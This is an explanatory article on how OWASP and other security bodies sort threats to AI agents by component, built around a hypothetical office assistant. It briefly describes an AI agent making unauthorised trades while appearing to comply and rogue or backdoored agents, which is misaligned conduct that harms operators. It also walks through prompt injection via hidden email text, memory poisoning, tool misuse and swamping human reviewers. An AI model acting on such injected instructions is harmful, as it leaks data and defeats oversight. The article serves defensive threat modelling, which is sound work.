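# How security bodies classify threats to AI agents by component

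## The parts of an AI agent and the purpose of a threat catalogue

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a file search or a mail program. Agents can leak data, delete records or spend money, either by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated them. In response, security organisations have produced threat catalogues, which list the ways such a system can fail or be abused and often suggest a control (a measure that prevents, detects or limits the threat) for each. Several of the best-known catalogues are organised by the parts of the agent, with entries for its memory, tools, planning, identity and messages to other agents, so a developer building one of those parts can look up the threats to it.

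### An office assistant and its components

A company might give its office staff an AI assistant that reads an employee's mail, searches company files and writes to the calendar. The assistant keeps notes from past sessions, logs in to company systems with its own credentials, and can pass work to a second agent that books travel. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), one of the main threat catalogues, uses a very similar product, an "enterprise copilot", as a worked example.

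When an employee asks the assistant to arrange a meeting in Lisbon, the language model breaks the request into steps (find the mail thread, see who is coming, look for a free day, send invitations, get flights) and revises them as results come in. This process is called planning. In ordinary software a programmer sets the order of operations beforehand, but here the model's output determines it while the program runs, so anyone who can influence that output can influence the order.

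Tools are functions the model can call. The model produces text that names a function and its arguments, the surrounding program runs the function, and the result is added to the text the model reads next. For example, a calendar tool carries out the assistant's commands, and whatever it returns becomes part of the text on which the model bases its next step.

An agent's memory can be short-term or long-term. Short-term memory is the information available to the model during one session. Long-term memory is stored after the session ends, and might include the employee's preference for morning flights or a supplier's new bank details. If someone plants a false note there, which is called memory poisoning, the assistant may act on it weeks later.

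Identity covers the accounts, keys and tokens the assistant uses to authenticate itself to other systems. OWASP warns that these machine accounts may lack the session-by-session oversight that a human login gets. Communication with other agents covers the messages between the assistant and the travel agent, and the trust each places in what the other sends.

These components are functions and need not be separate programs. OWASP observes that in most deployments, developers build all of these capabilities into one piece of software. The borders between components are also partly a matter of convention. For example, a store of documents that the assistant searches could count as a tool or as a data source in its own right.

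### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

An outsider sends the employee an email with an instruction hidden below the signature, in white text on a white background. The instruction is to search the company's files for salaries and put the findings into a calendar invitation to an outside address. The next morning, the employee asks the assistant to summarise the inbox. When the assistant reads the email, the hidden instruction becomes part of the same text as the employee's request, and the model includes it in its plan. It searches the files and sends the invitation without the employee clicking on anything or the attacker logging in.

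In indirect prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in content that it reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications they had built on GPT-4. They also pointed out that an assistant that reads and sends email could spread an injection from inbox to inbox, like a computer worm. Schneider's *Every Component Passed Review* describes a June 2025 demonstration in which researchers at Aim Labs successfully attacked Microsoft's Copilot by putting invisible text in an email to a user. The attack did not require anyone to open the email. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

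*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to fix by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website visitor types a database command into a form. Programmers prevented SQL injection by sending commands and form contents to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the contents as a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can only train the model, or mark up the text, so that it follows planted instructions less often. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the problem.

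The damage depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. Hardy's 1988 note *The Confused Deputy* illustrates this with a nearly true story about a company that sold computer time. Its compiler (a program that translates source code) had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing file. A user who had learned that file's name told the compiler to write debugging output to it, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permissions and the user's, and no way to specify which it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which he did not have.

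A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone tricks into using them for a person who lacks them. The office assistant can become one without any hidden text. Suppose its credentials open the salary folder and a junior employee's do not. If the file system checks only the assistant's credentials, the junior employee can read the folder by asking the assistant for its contents. Indirect prompt injection gives people who have no account the same opportunity.

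The assistant is worse off than the compiler in one respect. Hardy's programmers knew which file the compiler wrote for the user and which for the company, but they had no way to express it. A language model has no dependable record of who each sentence came from, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". The resulting advice is to put the limits into ordinary code outside the model. One rule, which the post takes from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that rule, the assistant would lose its file search while reading mail from strangers. This would have stopped the salary leak, but it would also stop the assistant from answering a customer's question from the company's files, which may be why the company bought it.

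### Threat modelling and STRIDE

Threat modelling is the structured practice of asking what a system is, what can go wrong with it and what to do about it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, puts it as four questions:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good enough job?

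For the office assistant, a team would begin by drawing the system, showing which mailboxes and folders the assistant can reach, whose credentials it uses and where outside text comes in. It would then list possible failures, including the planted email. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains that the third question is deliberately worded more broadly than "how do we fix it", since a team may also accept a risk, transfer it to someone else or drop the feature. The company might decide that the assistant should not have access to the salary folder. For the last question, the team reviews its own work, including whether anyone actually made the change. A threat catalogue helps mostly with the question of what can go wrong, because a team working from memory will find only the threats it happens to remember. A catalogue that also lists controls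 gives the team a start on what to do.

The best-known aid of this kind is STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) wrote for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*, with Windows, Exchange and Office in mind. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (doing something and being able to deny it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Their definition of a threat covers any undesirable occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", although most of their examples involve an intruder. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, later described a procedure for applying STRIDE. A team draws the system as processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties, marks the boundaries between trusted and untrusted elements, and looks up in a table which of the six threats apply to each type of element. For example, all six apply to a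 process, but only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to a data store. Hernan and colleagues conceded that parts that each resist a threat may not resist it when combined.

Agents fit this scheme poorly. The table requires every element to have one type, but *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, objects that an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds that threat modelling developed around software that follows known paths and handles untrusted input as data, whereas in an agent an email can work as a command and the same input can produce different results on different runs. The categories also change meaning. Elevation of privilege used to mean gaining an administrator's rights on a machine, but in *STRIDE-AI* (2026),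 an adaptation of the method, it means jailbreaking, or getting a model past its restrictions.

STRIDE still works on the conventional software around the model. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) applied it at three trust boundaries in the program that runs an agent, found four of the six categories relevant, and used those four to derive a list of code flaws sorted by component. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) also keeps STRIDE for the system as a whole but supplies a separate list of prompts for analysing the language model inside it. OWASP judged that STRIDE needs extending for AI, and worked from its own reference architecture, a generic diagram of an agent, instead of an established method.

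### Who publishes the catalogues

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community whose lists of common web flaws have circulated among programmers for two decades. It has no regulatory powers. Its authority comes from the use of its work and from the people who contribute. In the presentation *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, counts hundreds of contributors and names reviewers from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, publishes guidance for companies that sell or use cloud services, and its site has material on MAESTRO, which sorts threats by architectural layer. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of techniques for attacking AI systems. Like OWASP, it has no regulatory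 powers.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes standards and guidelines. Some of these bind federal agencies, but private firms adopt its AI risk framework by choice. The national cyber agencies are the closest to state power, but they too have mainly given advice on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its recommendations are strict: organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad access to sensitive data. A company that followed them would not give the office assistant access to the salary folder.

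Most of the catalogues are therefore voluntary, but the threat modelling they support is not always. Infosecurity Magazine reports that several Southeast Asian countries introduced bills in 2024 that would require threat modelling for critical infrastructure. An operator under such a law would need to identify what can go wrong, and a published catalogue is the easiest place to find that information.

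The bodies also share people. OWASP's catalogue lists Ken Huang, who devised MAESTRO, as a core contributor and gives the Cloud Security Alliance as one of his affiliations. NIST's lead on adversarial AI reviewed the catalogue. Agreement between two of these catalogues is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had worked independently.

### Choosing an ordering

The compiler of a threat catalogue has to choose how to group the threats. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues grouped indirect prompt injection threats by what an attacker gains, such as stolen information, fraud or intrusion. They chose this over grouping by technique because they wanted a scheme that would survive changes in techniques and models. Their list helps a manager see what a planted email could do to the firm, but an engineer who wants to know which part of the assistant to change has to read all of it.

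The Threat Modeling Manifesto recommends making several representations of a system because no single view is ideal. Starting with the parts is practical, according to Shostack, because each team can best deal with threats to what it is building, and analysts who keep widening the view to catch threats from combinations end up with fewer findings that anyone can act on. Catalogues sorted by component or by layer suit that division of labour. There are three other ways to organise threats. Records of attacks follow the steps of an intrusion. Analysts working in a tradition from safety engineering look for unsafe interactions between parts that may each be working correctly. Researchers concerned with the effects of AI on people sort by harm, meaning the loss someone suffers, inside or outside the organisation that runs the agent. The leaked salary file would appear in all four schemes, but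 in different places.

| Ordering | Where the salary leak appears | What a reader can find out quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Component or layer | Under tools (the calendar), planning (the changed goal) and identity (the wide credentials) | Which threats concern the part that my team builds |
| Attack step | Under entry by email, collection of files and removal of data | How far an intruder has got and what is likely to follow |
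| Unsafe interaction | Under sending an outside invitation that contains confidential text | Which actions are dangerous in which circumstances |
| Harm | Under loss of privacy for the staff whose salaries leaked | Who suffers, and how badly |

The staff whose salaries leaked may never have used the assistant. A component catalogue can mention them in the text of an entry, but its headings list the calendar, the plan and the credentials, so a reader working through the headings has to remember to consider the staff.

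## Sorting by component in OWASP's threat catalogue

When OWASP (2024) announced its project on securing agents, it planned to emphasize long-term memory and the difficulty of keeping people in control as agents multiply. OWASP published the catalogue, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, on 17 February 2025, with fifteen threats numbered T1 to T15. Version 1.1, released in December 2025, added abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other (T16) and supply chain compromise (T17). In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) called this a "minor update" that brought the catalogue into line with the ranked Top 10 they were releasing. They also called the catalogue the first of its kind and reported that Microsoft's work on how agents fail refers to it.

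The catalogue covers only agents built on language models, and only threats that agents introduce or change. For other threats, such as ordinary web flaws or insecure programming interfaces, OWASP refers readers to other lists, including its own Top 10 for language model applications. Briefly's *OWASP Flags Tool Misuse as Critical Threat for Agentic AI*, a news summary of the first version, noted that most of the fifteen threats also occur in chatbots. OWASP partly acknowledges this, since many entries name the older threat they extend. Tool misuse, for instance, extends what the language model list calls excessive agency. A team that used only the agent catalogue would therefore have gaps in its coverage. The catalogue only briefly discusses weaknesses in the document stores that agents search, for example, because the language model list already covers them.

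### The reference architecture

OWASP's reference architecture centres on an application that carries out tasks for a user, often while the user is away. The application accepts ordinary language, and sometimes files, images or sound. It reasons by calling one or more language models, which may run locally or elsewhere, and acts by calling services, which range from built-in functions to remote systems. It keeps long-term memory in an external store and draws on other data sources, such as a vector database, which indexes documents by meaning so that the agent can retrieve relevant passages.

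OWASP describes three capabilities of an agent: planning and reasoning, memory, and tool use. It breaks planning into steps, in which an agent may divide a goal into subgoals, reason through them in sequence, and then reflect by evaluating its past actions and changing its plan accordingly. An attacker can target each of these steps.

The multi-agent version repeats the same design and adds a channel between the agents and, optionally, a coordinator that assigns work. The agents may specialise, so that one plans a software release, another monitors it and a third reverses it if something breaks. The relevant protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between an agent and its tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for messages between agents.

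### Six questions and seventeen threats

A designer finds the relevant threats by answering six yes-or-no questions about the system. Each yes leads to a group of threats, and the groups do not follow the order of the T-numbers.

| Question | Threat | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the agent determine its own steps? | T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation | An attacker redirects the agent's plan or objective |
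| | T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | The agent takes harmful or forbidden actions in pursuit of a goal, sometimes while appearing to comply |
| | T8 Repudiation and untraceability | Poor logs leave nobody able to establish what the agent did or why |
| 2. Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 Memory poisoning | An attacker plants false or malicious content in the agent's memory |
| | T5 Cascading hallucination attacks | A plausible falsehood from the model spreads through memory, tools or other agents |
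| 3. Does it act through tools, commands or integrations? | T2 Tool misuse | An attacker gets the agent to do damage with tools it has permission to use |
| | T3 Privilege compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed permissions to do something unauthorised |
| | T4 Resource overload | An attacker exhausts computing power, memory or outside services |
| | T11 Unexpected remote code execution and code attacks | An attacker gets the agent to write or run malicious code |
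| | T16 Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse | An attacker exploits flaws in protocols such as MCP and A2A |
| | T17 Supply chain compromise | A model, library, tool or prompt from upstream brings harmful behaviour with it |
| 4. Does it rely on authentication? | T9 Identity spoofing and impersonation | An attacker poses as an agent, a user or a service |
| 5. Does it need human engagement? | T10 Overwhelming human in the loop | An attacker overloads or confuses the people who approve the agent's actions |
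| | T15 Human manipulation | An attacker uses the agent to mislead someone who trusts it |
| 6. Does it rely on several interacting agents? | T12 Agent communication poisoning | An attacker puts false information into messages between agents |
| | T13 Rogue agents | A malicious or compromised agent operates inside the system, beyond normal monitoring |
| | T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems | A person exploits delegation and trust between agents |

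**Planning.** The planted email in the office assistant's inbox is a case of goal manipulation (T6). OWASP distinguishes this threat from plain prompt injection because an injected objective can shape the agent's reasoning over many later steps. In one scenario, an attacker adds small subgoals one at a time, and the agent drifts from its purpose while its reasoning still looks logical. In another, the attacker sends the agent into endless self-assessment, so it never acts.

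OWASP suggests validating plans, limiting how far the agent may revise its own objectives, and having a second model flag significant departures from the goal. The gradual version looks hardest to catch this way, because no single step has to be significant. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have influenced.

The other two planning threats, T7 and T8, are quite different. OWASP's example of T7 is a trading agent that puts profit targets above the rules and makes unauthorised trades. One of OWASP's two definitions of T7 requires no attacker. OWASP recommends human confirmation for risky actions and says that work on this threat is at an early stage. T8 concerns an agent's records. If a financial agent's logs omit some transactions, investigators cannot trace a fraud, so OWASP recommends cryptographically signed logs that nobody can alter.

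**Memory.** In OWASP's first scenario for memory poisoning (T1), an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until the agent stores it. The agent then registers chartered flights as free, and bookings go through without payment. In another scenario, an attacker splits an attempt to gain administrator rights across several sessions, so the agent never sees enough of the exchange at once to recognise the attempt. If several agents share a memory, one false refund policy stored there can affect them all.

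Most of the controls apply either before or after the agent stores something. Before, software scans the new entry and records its source, and another agent or an outside source confirms anything that will persist beyond the session. Afterwards, the team keeps snapshots to restore an earlier state if needed and watches for entries that change unusually often. Applying all this to every memory would take a lot of resources, so someone has to decide which memories matter. A company might well want outside confirmation of a supplier's new bank details, but it would hardly want it for an employee's preference for morning flights.

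T5 belongs to the same group because memory can reinforce a falsehood each time the agent recalls it. In OWASP's example, an agent mistakes a suspicious payment for a legitimate one, and other agents then validate the mistake and act on it. The main remedy is a second check on the model's output before it is used in a critical decision. OWASP acknowledges that this check has the same scaling problem as human review.

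The **tools** group has six threats, more than a third of the catalogue. Tool misuse (T2) stays within the agent's permissions. In one scenario, an attacker manipulates a booking system's function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one. In another, a customer service agent uses one tool to retrieve the records of valuable customers and its email tool to send them out. A limit on seats per booking would stop the first attack. The second is harder to stop because the agent may have good reasons to use either tool, and the danger comes from using them in sequence. OWASP recommends checking each call before it runs, granting a tool only for as long as the task needs it, and looking for chains of commands that bypass a policy.

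Privilege compromise (T3) applies when the permissions themselves are wrong. For example, an attacker might persuade an agent to take on temporary administrator rights for troubleshooting and then use a misconfiguration to keep them. Distinguishing T3 from tool misuse (T2) requires judging what the agent should have been able to do. A leak from the salary folder is tool misuse if the company meant the office assistant to read that folder, but it also involves privilege compromise if the company granted that access by mistake.

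Among the remaining tool threats, resource overload (T4) includes attacks that trigger so many outside calls that the agent uses up its quota and legitimate users get no service. For T11, OWASP describes a server-management agent that writes configuration scripts containing hidden commands to extract passwords and turn off logging. In a T16 scenario, a malicious agent joins an A2A exchange and approves the deletion of data without the user's consent.

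OWASP illustrates T17 with a real attack on Amazon's Q coding agent. The attacker added a prompt to the agent's code repository telling the agent to wipe the system to a near-factory state. Amazon unknowingly published the prompt in version 1.84.0, which reached thousands of developers, but the prompt failed to work as intended. OWASP recommends defending against this threat by signing components, keeping an inventory of everything the agent is built from, and peer-reviewing prompts the way programmers review code.

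**Authentication.** The fourth question leads only to T9. In its most detailed scenario, an attacker finds a long-lived access token for a company's agent in badly configured cloud storage and uses it to call the company's services directly, bypassing the restrictions built into the agent's conversation. Other systems accept the agent's identity, so the access lasts until someone revokes or replaces the token. Short-lived credentials would shorten that period. OWASP also recommends that agents authenticate each other and that a second model be used to detect behaviour inconsistent with an agent's history.

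An agent that accepts commands from anyone does not rely on authentication, so its designer would answer no to this question as worded and skip T9. Yet agents that never check identity are the easiest to deceive about it.

**People.** Many agents have a person approve important actions, and T10 covers attacks on that safeguard. In OWASP's example, an attacker uses prompt injection to make an expense-claims agent send reviewers thousands of trivial approval requests, and the tired reviewers approve a few large fraudulent ones. OWASP proposes ranking requests by risk, approving the low-risk ones automatically, limiting notifications and spreading the work among reviewers. This would relieve the reviewers, but it would also give attackers a reason to make fraudulent requests look low-risk.

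In human manipulation (T15), an attacker uses the agent to trick a person into taking a harmful action. For example, a compromised assistant replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and an employee who trusts the assistant makes the transfer. OWASP suggests limiting the agent's ability to show links and filtering its responses for signs of manipulation.

In systems with several agents, a rogue agent (T13) may be an impostor or a legitimate agent that someone has compromised. In one scenario, a single agent in a financial system has a backdoor in its reasoning. Other agents take in its output as part of their normal work, which spreads the malicious logic until the whole process for approving transactions is unsafe. OWASP notes that no cryptographic method yet exists to prove that a language model is in its proper state. Operators therefore have to rely on controlled hosting,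 regular attack exercises and monitoring, and they should isolate a suspect agent together with its memory and message history.

T12 and T14 also exploit trust between agents. In T12, an attacker forges messages that lead agents to accept a consensus they never reached. In T14, a person passes a request back and forth between two agents until the system grants it as though one of them had already checked it. Message authentication helps against T12 but not T14, where every message is genuine. For T14, OWASP recommends restricting delegation and dividing tasks so that no chain of agents can accumulate privileges.

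### The six playbooks

OWASP groups the controls into six playbooks, numbered to match the questions, so a designer who answers yes to the second question goes to Playbook 2. Each playbook has a proactive step to prevent attacks, a reactive step to respond to them and a detective step to monitor for them. The table gives one or two measures from each step.

| Playbook | Proactive | Reactive | Detective |
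|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasoning | Restrict the agent's tools | Block unintended changes of goal | Keep logs that nobody can alter |
| 2. Memory | Validate entries before storing them | Roll back to an earlier state | Trace how stored knowledge changed |
| 3. Tools and supply chain | Run tools in a sandbox and reset it after each use | Require the user's approval for financial, medical or administrative actions | Suspend processes that exceed resource limits |
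| 4. Identity and privilege | Issue credentials that expire quickly | Withdraw elevated permissions automatically | Flag privileged actions outside an agent's normal scope |
| 5. Human review | Rank approvals by risk | Track requests to change the agent's goals | Log the cases in which reviewers overrule the agent |
| 6. Several agents | Authenticate and encrypt messages | Isolate rogue agents and revoke their privileges | Flag actions that one agent refused and another later approved |

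OWASP applies its labels loosely. For example, it lists suspending a process as detection, although that is a response to a problem. Some measures appear in more than one playbook, which OWASP explains by common security needs. Privilege management belongs in both Playbook 3 and Playbook 4 because an agent's permissions matter both when it calls a tool and when it proves its identity.

Playbook 5 is a weaker case. All six of its reactive and detective measures also appear word for word in Playbook 1. Its reactive step is titled "Identify AI-Induced Human Manipulation", but both measures under it track changes in the agent's goals. The filter for manipulated responses, which the T15 entry recommends, is in Playbook 1, and no playbook includes the limit on links. A team worried about the false bank details would naturally turn to the playbook on people, but would find little there to protect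 the employee who makes the transfer.

### Running the questions on the office assistant

The assistant decides for itself how to arrange the Lisbon meeting, so the answer to the first question is yes. The planted email can change its plan (T6). If the company keeps no record of what the assistant read and sent, it may never learn that the salary data leaked (T8). The team must also consider whether the assistant might cut corners to finish a task, for example by cancelling other people's meetings to free a room (T7).

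The agent keeps notes between sessions, so the team considers a false entry for a supplier's account (T1) and a mistaken summary that later sessions treat as fact (T5). Its tools add six more threats. In OWASP's own model of an enterprise copilot, an attacker uses the calendar to send out sensitive data in an invitation (T2) and a misconfigured document search to reach restricted files (T3). In the same model, a prompt template loaded silently from a remote source makes the copilot suggest steps that leak customer data (T17). The team also considers exhausted quotas (T4), malicious code (T11) and weaknesses in the protocol that connects the tools (T16).

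The assistant logs in with its own credentials, which someone could steal (T9). Employees confirm some of its actions (T10) and believe most of what it tells them (T15). The assistant also passes trips to a travel agent, which might receive false messages (T12), turn malicious (T13) or accept a request because the assistant appears to have already approved it (T14).

All six answers are yes, so the team ends up with all seventeen threats. OWASP's copilot model lists only eleven. It leaves out overload (T4), cascading hallucination (T5), overwhelmed reviewers and the three multi-agent threats. Some of the difference comes from the design, since OWASP's copilot has no partner agent. But the copilot has a memory and tools, so the decision path would have led to T5 and T4 as well. OWASP evidently made a further selection beyond the six questions, and a team following the path would have to make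 its own.

The exercise gives the team a list of threats it can divide among component owners. The people who run the memory store get T1 and T5, whoever administers accounts gets T3 and T9, and the owner of the calendar integration gets T2. Many of the entries start from the same planted email, but each owner receives a description of what that email could do to their own component.

### OWASP's case for sorting by component

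OWASP observes that some of the notable threats to agents result from new components in the architecture. For example, once developers give a chatbot long-term memory, it can carry a planted falsehood from one week to the next. A security team that already knows how to protect a web application can therefore use a list organised around the new components to see what it still has to learn.

OWASP also wanted newcomers to be able to use the catalogue. Its intended readers include developers, architects and testers as well as security specialists, and OWASP argues that formal methods can deter beginners. The six questions require much less preparation, because a developer can tell whether the product stores memories without having heard of STRIDE. OWASP considered the layer-based MAESTRO and praised its detail, but MAESTRO also covers traditional machine learning and application threats, which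 OWASP wanted to leave to its other lists. It still advises organisations to adopt whichever method suits them.

Sorting by component also matches how companies divide their work. A memory store, a tool server and a login service all appear on an architecture diagram, and each usually has someone responsible for it. Engineers can install a control at each one, such as a validation check in front of the store, a sandbox around the tool or an expiry date on the credential. The component ordering already identifies which part of the system a threat affects. If the catalogue instead had an entry called "loss of confidential data", a manager would have to work out which parts the data passes through before assigning it to anyone.

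The ordering also lets a team skip threats to components its agent does not have, though most of the threats will usually still apply. An agent by definition chooses its steps and uses tools, and inside a company it almost always relies on some form of authentication. The answer to the first, third and fourth questions will therefore nearly always be yes, and those questions cover ten of the seventeen threats. A team can skip at most seven, by building an agent with no memory, no human involvement and no partner agents, which is still a useful reduction for a small product.

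### Where the sorting breaks down

OWASP's point that an agent's capabilities are usually not separate programs weakens the argument from ownership. Its list of deployable parts includes the external memory store and the tools, but not planning. Planning happens in the text that the model produces, so no team runs a planning server that it could put a check in front of. Much of Playbook 1 therefore addresses planning indirectly, by restricting tools, filtering outputs and keeping logs. In a small product, one team may own the entire program, and then the ordering divides up that team's reading without assigning work to anyone. Some of the six questions are also not about components. Authentication is a mechanism that several parts use, and human engagement concerns people outside the software.

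A deeper difficulty is that some headings name where an attack enters and others name where it does damage. Memory poisoning (T1) is named for the entry point, while tool misuse (T2) is named for the damage. Three of the six tool misuse scenarios begin outside the tools, one each in the agent's persistent memory, a vector database and an injected prompt. If an attacker plants a false memory that later causes the agent to misuse a tool, the incident belongs equally under T1 and T2. This overlap does little harm to a team listing possible threats, since seeing the same attack twice is better than missing it. It matters more to anyone counting incidents by type, because two careful people could file the same event differently. An engineer who secures only the tools also addresses only the last stage of the three attacks that begin elsewhere.

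The grouping of threats has similar problems. T8 is listed under independent planning because an agent's many parallel lines of reasoning are hard to trace. But an agent that follows a fixed script also needs logs, and its designer would answer no to the first question and could miss T8. T16 has "inter-agent" in its name but is listed under tools. That makes sense for MCP, which connects an agent to its tools, but less sense for A2A, which connects agents to each other. A designer who looked only in the group for several agents would not find T16.

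The playbooks add to the confusion about T16. OWASP's overview assigns it to Playbooks 3 and 4, but neither lists it among the threats it mitigates, although both contain measures against protocol misuse. Version 1.1 has other errors left over from revision. The introduction to the controls gives the number of playbooks as five, but there are six. Playbook 6 refers readers to the fifth question instead of the sixth. One passage still explains that OWASP has introduced no new supply chain threat because the language model list covers the subject, but T17, a supply chain threat, appears a few pages later. These errors would not mislead a careful reader for long, but a company that copied the overview into a compliance checklist would also copy its mismatches with the playbooks.

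OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (2025), published in July of that year to complement the catalogue, gives technical advice for building agents and arranges the threats more flexibly. As SecurityCareers.help's *Securing the Autonomous Frontier* summarises it, the guide divides an agent into six key components: the language model, the orchestration that controls the flow of work, the reasoning method, the memory, the tool frameworks and the operating environment. It lists T-numbers under each component and allows them to repeat, and six of the thirteen threats in the summary appear more than once. Privilege compromise (T3) appears under memory, tools and the operating environment, since a memory that mixes information from different contexts can expose data just as an overprivileged tool can. An engineer responsible for memory would learn of that danger from the guide, whereas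 the decision path presents T3 only as a threat to agents that use tools. The second version, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, came out on 10 November 2026 and covers identity and access controls, runtime protection and the supply chain, for both single agents and groups of them.

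## The OWASP Top 10 for agents and its single-component lists

The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (OWASP, 2025) lists the risks that OWASP considers most critical. OWASP published it on 9 December 2025 after work by more than 100 contributors. The list joined a growing set of companion material, which includes FinBot, an application for hacking exercises, and a guide to governance, according to an OWASP press release (2025).

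### The ten entries and the older threats

Each entry has a label from ASI01 to ASI10. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* notes that every entry refers to the language model list and to OWASP's underlying agent threats. The T-numbers in the right-hand column here were matched to the entries by comparing definitions, so some matches are a matter of judgement.

| Entry | What happens | Matching threats |
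|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do | T6 |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | T2 |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | An agent acts with credentials or roles that it should not have | T3, T14, part of T9 |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The agent loads a malicious or altered tool, prompt, model or outside agent | T17, part of T16 |
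| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | T11 |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False or malicious content in memory, a document store or the current session steers later behaviour | T1 |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | T12, parts of T9 and T16 |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault or malicious event spreads and grows across connected agents | T5 |
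| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent too much | T10, T15 |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent acts against its purpose while appearing legitimate | T7, T13 |
| No entry of its own | | T4, T8 |

By splitting T16, the Top 10 resolves the threat's awkward placement under tools in the catalogue. A malicious tool server now belongs to the supply chain (ASI04), and a forged message between agents belongs to communication (ASI07). The Top 10 also broadens two other threats. Memory poisoning now covers the document stores that the catalogue had mostly left to the language model list, and cascading failures can begin with any fault, whereas T5 covered only falsehoods produced by a model.

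Merging T10 and T15 into ASI09 obscures the difference between reviewer fatigue and misplaced trust. A reviewer who approves a fraudulent expense claim after thousands of trivial requests is tired, and may not trust the agent at all. A team that read only ASI09 might warn its staff against trusting the agent too much but do nothing to reduce the number of requests.

Resource overload (T4) and poor logging (T8) have no entry in the Top 10 for agents. The language model list already covers overload as "unbounded consumption". Sotiropoulos treats logging as a countermeasure and recommends recording everything along with where it came from. A missing log rarely causes an incident by itself, which may be why poor logging is not among the ten.

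### What the headings name

Five of the ten headings name a part of the system: tools, identity, the supply chain, memory and communication between agents. Goal hijack and unexpected code execution are results an attacker achieves. Cascading failures are a pattern of spread that can start anywhere. Human-agent trust exploitation involves a weakness in the people using the agent, and "rogue agents" describes how a whole agent behaves. OWASP seems to have hesitated over the first entry, goal hijack, since some of Sotiropoulos's slides still have an earlier title, "Agent Behavior Hijack".

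Because the headings are of such different kinds, one event can fit several of them. In Sotiropoulos's example for ASI09, a copilot tells a finance worker that a supplier payment has passed the policy checks, and the worker approves it. The payment is fraudulent, and a poisoned memory entry made the check go wrong, so the example would fit ASI06 equally well. OWASP has also put a real event under two headings. The catalogue uses the attack on Amazon's Q coding agent to illustrate supply chain compromise, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it to illustrate tool misuse in their announcement of the Top 10 the same month. Both choices are reasonable, because the attacker got in through the code repository and meant to do the damage with the agent's tools.

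A third OWASP project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), found much the same overlap. It has its own list of ten agent risks, and when OWASP mapped the Top 10 onto that list, every ASI entry matched one main risk and two secondary ones. AIVSS treats rogue agents as a condition that emerges when access control, traceability and goal enforcement fail together, rather than as a separate vulnerability.

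Sotiropoulos and colleagues built the list this way because they wanted its entries to respond to things that had already happened, which they call "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters". People remember one incident for how the attacker got in, another for the damage and a third for how strangely the agent behaved, rather than for the component involved, and the headings probably reflect that. A manager deciding what to worry about first may well find such a list more persuasive than a tidier one.

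The evidence is uneven, however. The launch announcement names a case for six of the ten entries, including an exploit of a GitHub tool server (ASI04) and an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini (ASI06). Some of these cases, including EchoLeak, were demonstrations by researchers. The announcement names no case for identity abuse, inter-agent communication, cascading failures or misplaced trust. For these, Sotiropoulos's slides use hypothetical scenarios, such as a security agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack and sets off a chain of network shutdowns. The entries on inter-agent communication and cascading failures, which depend most on having several agents, therefore rest mainly on expert judgement about what is likely to happen.

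The mixture also makes the list harder to divide among engineers. The owner of the memory store can take ASI06, but no single team owns cascading failures, so a company has to appoint someone to handle them.

### Least agency

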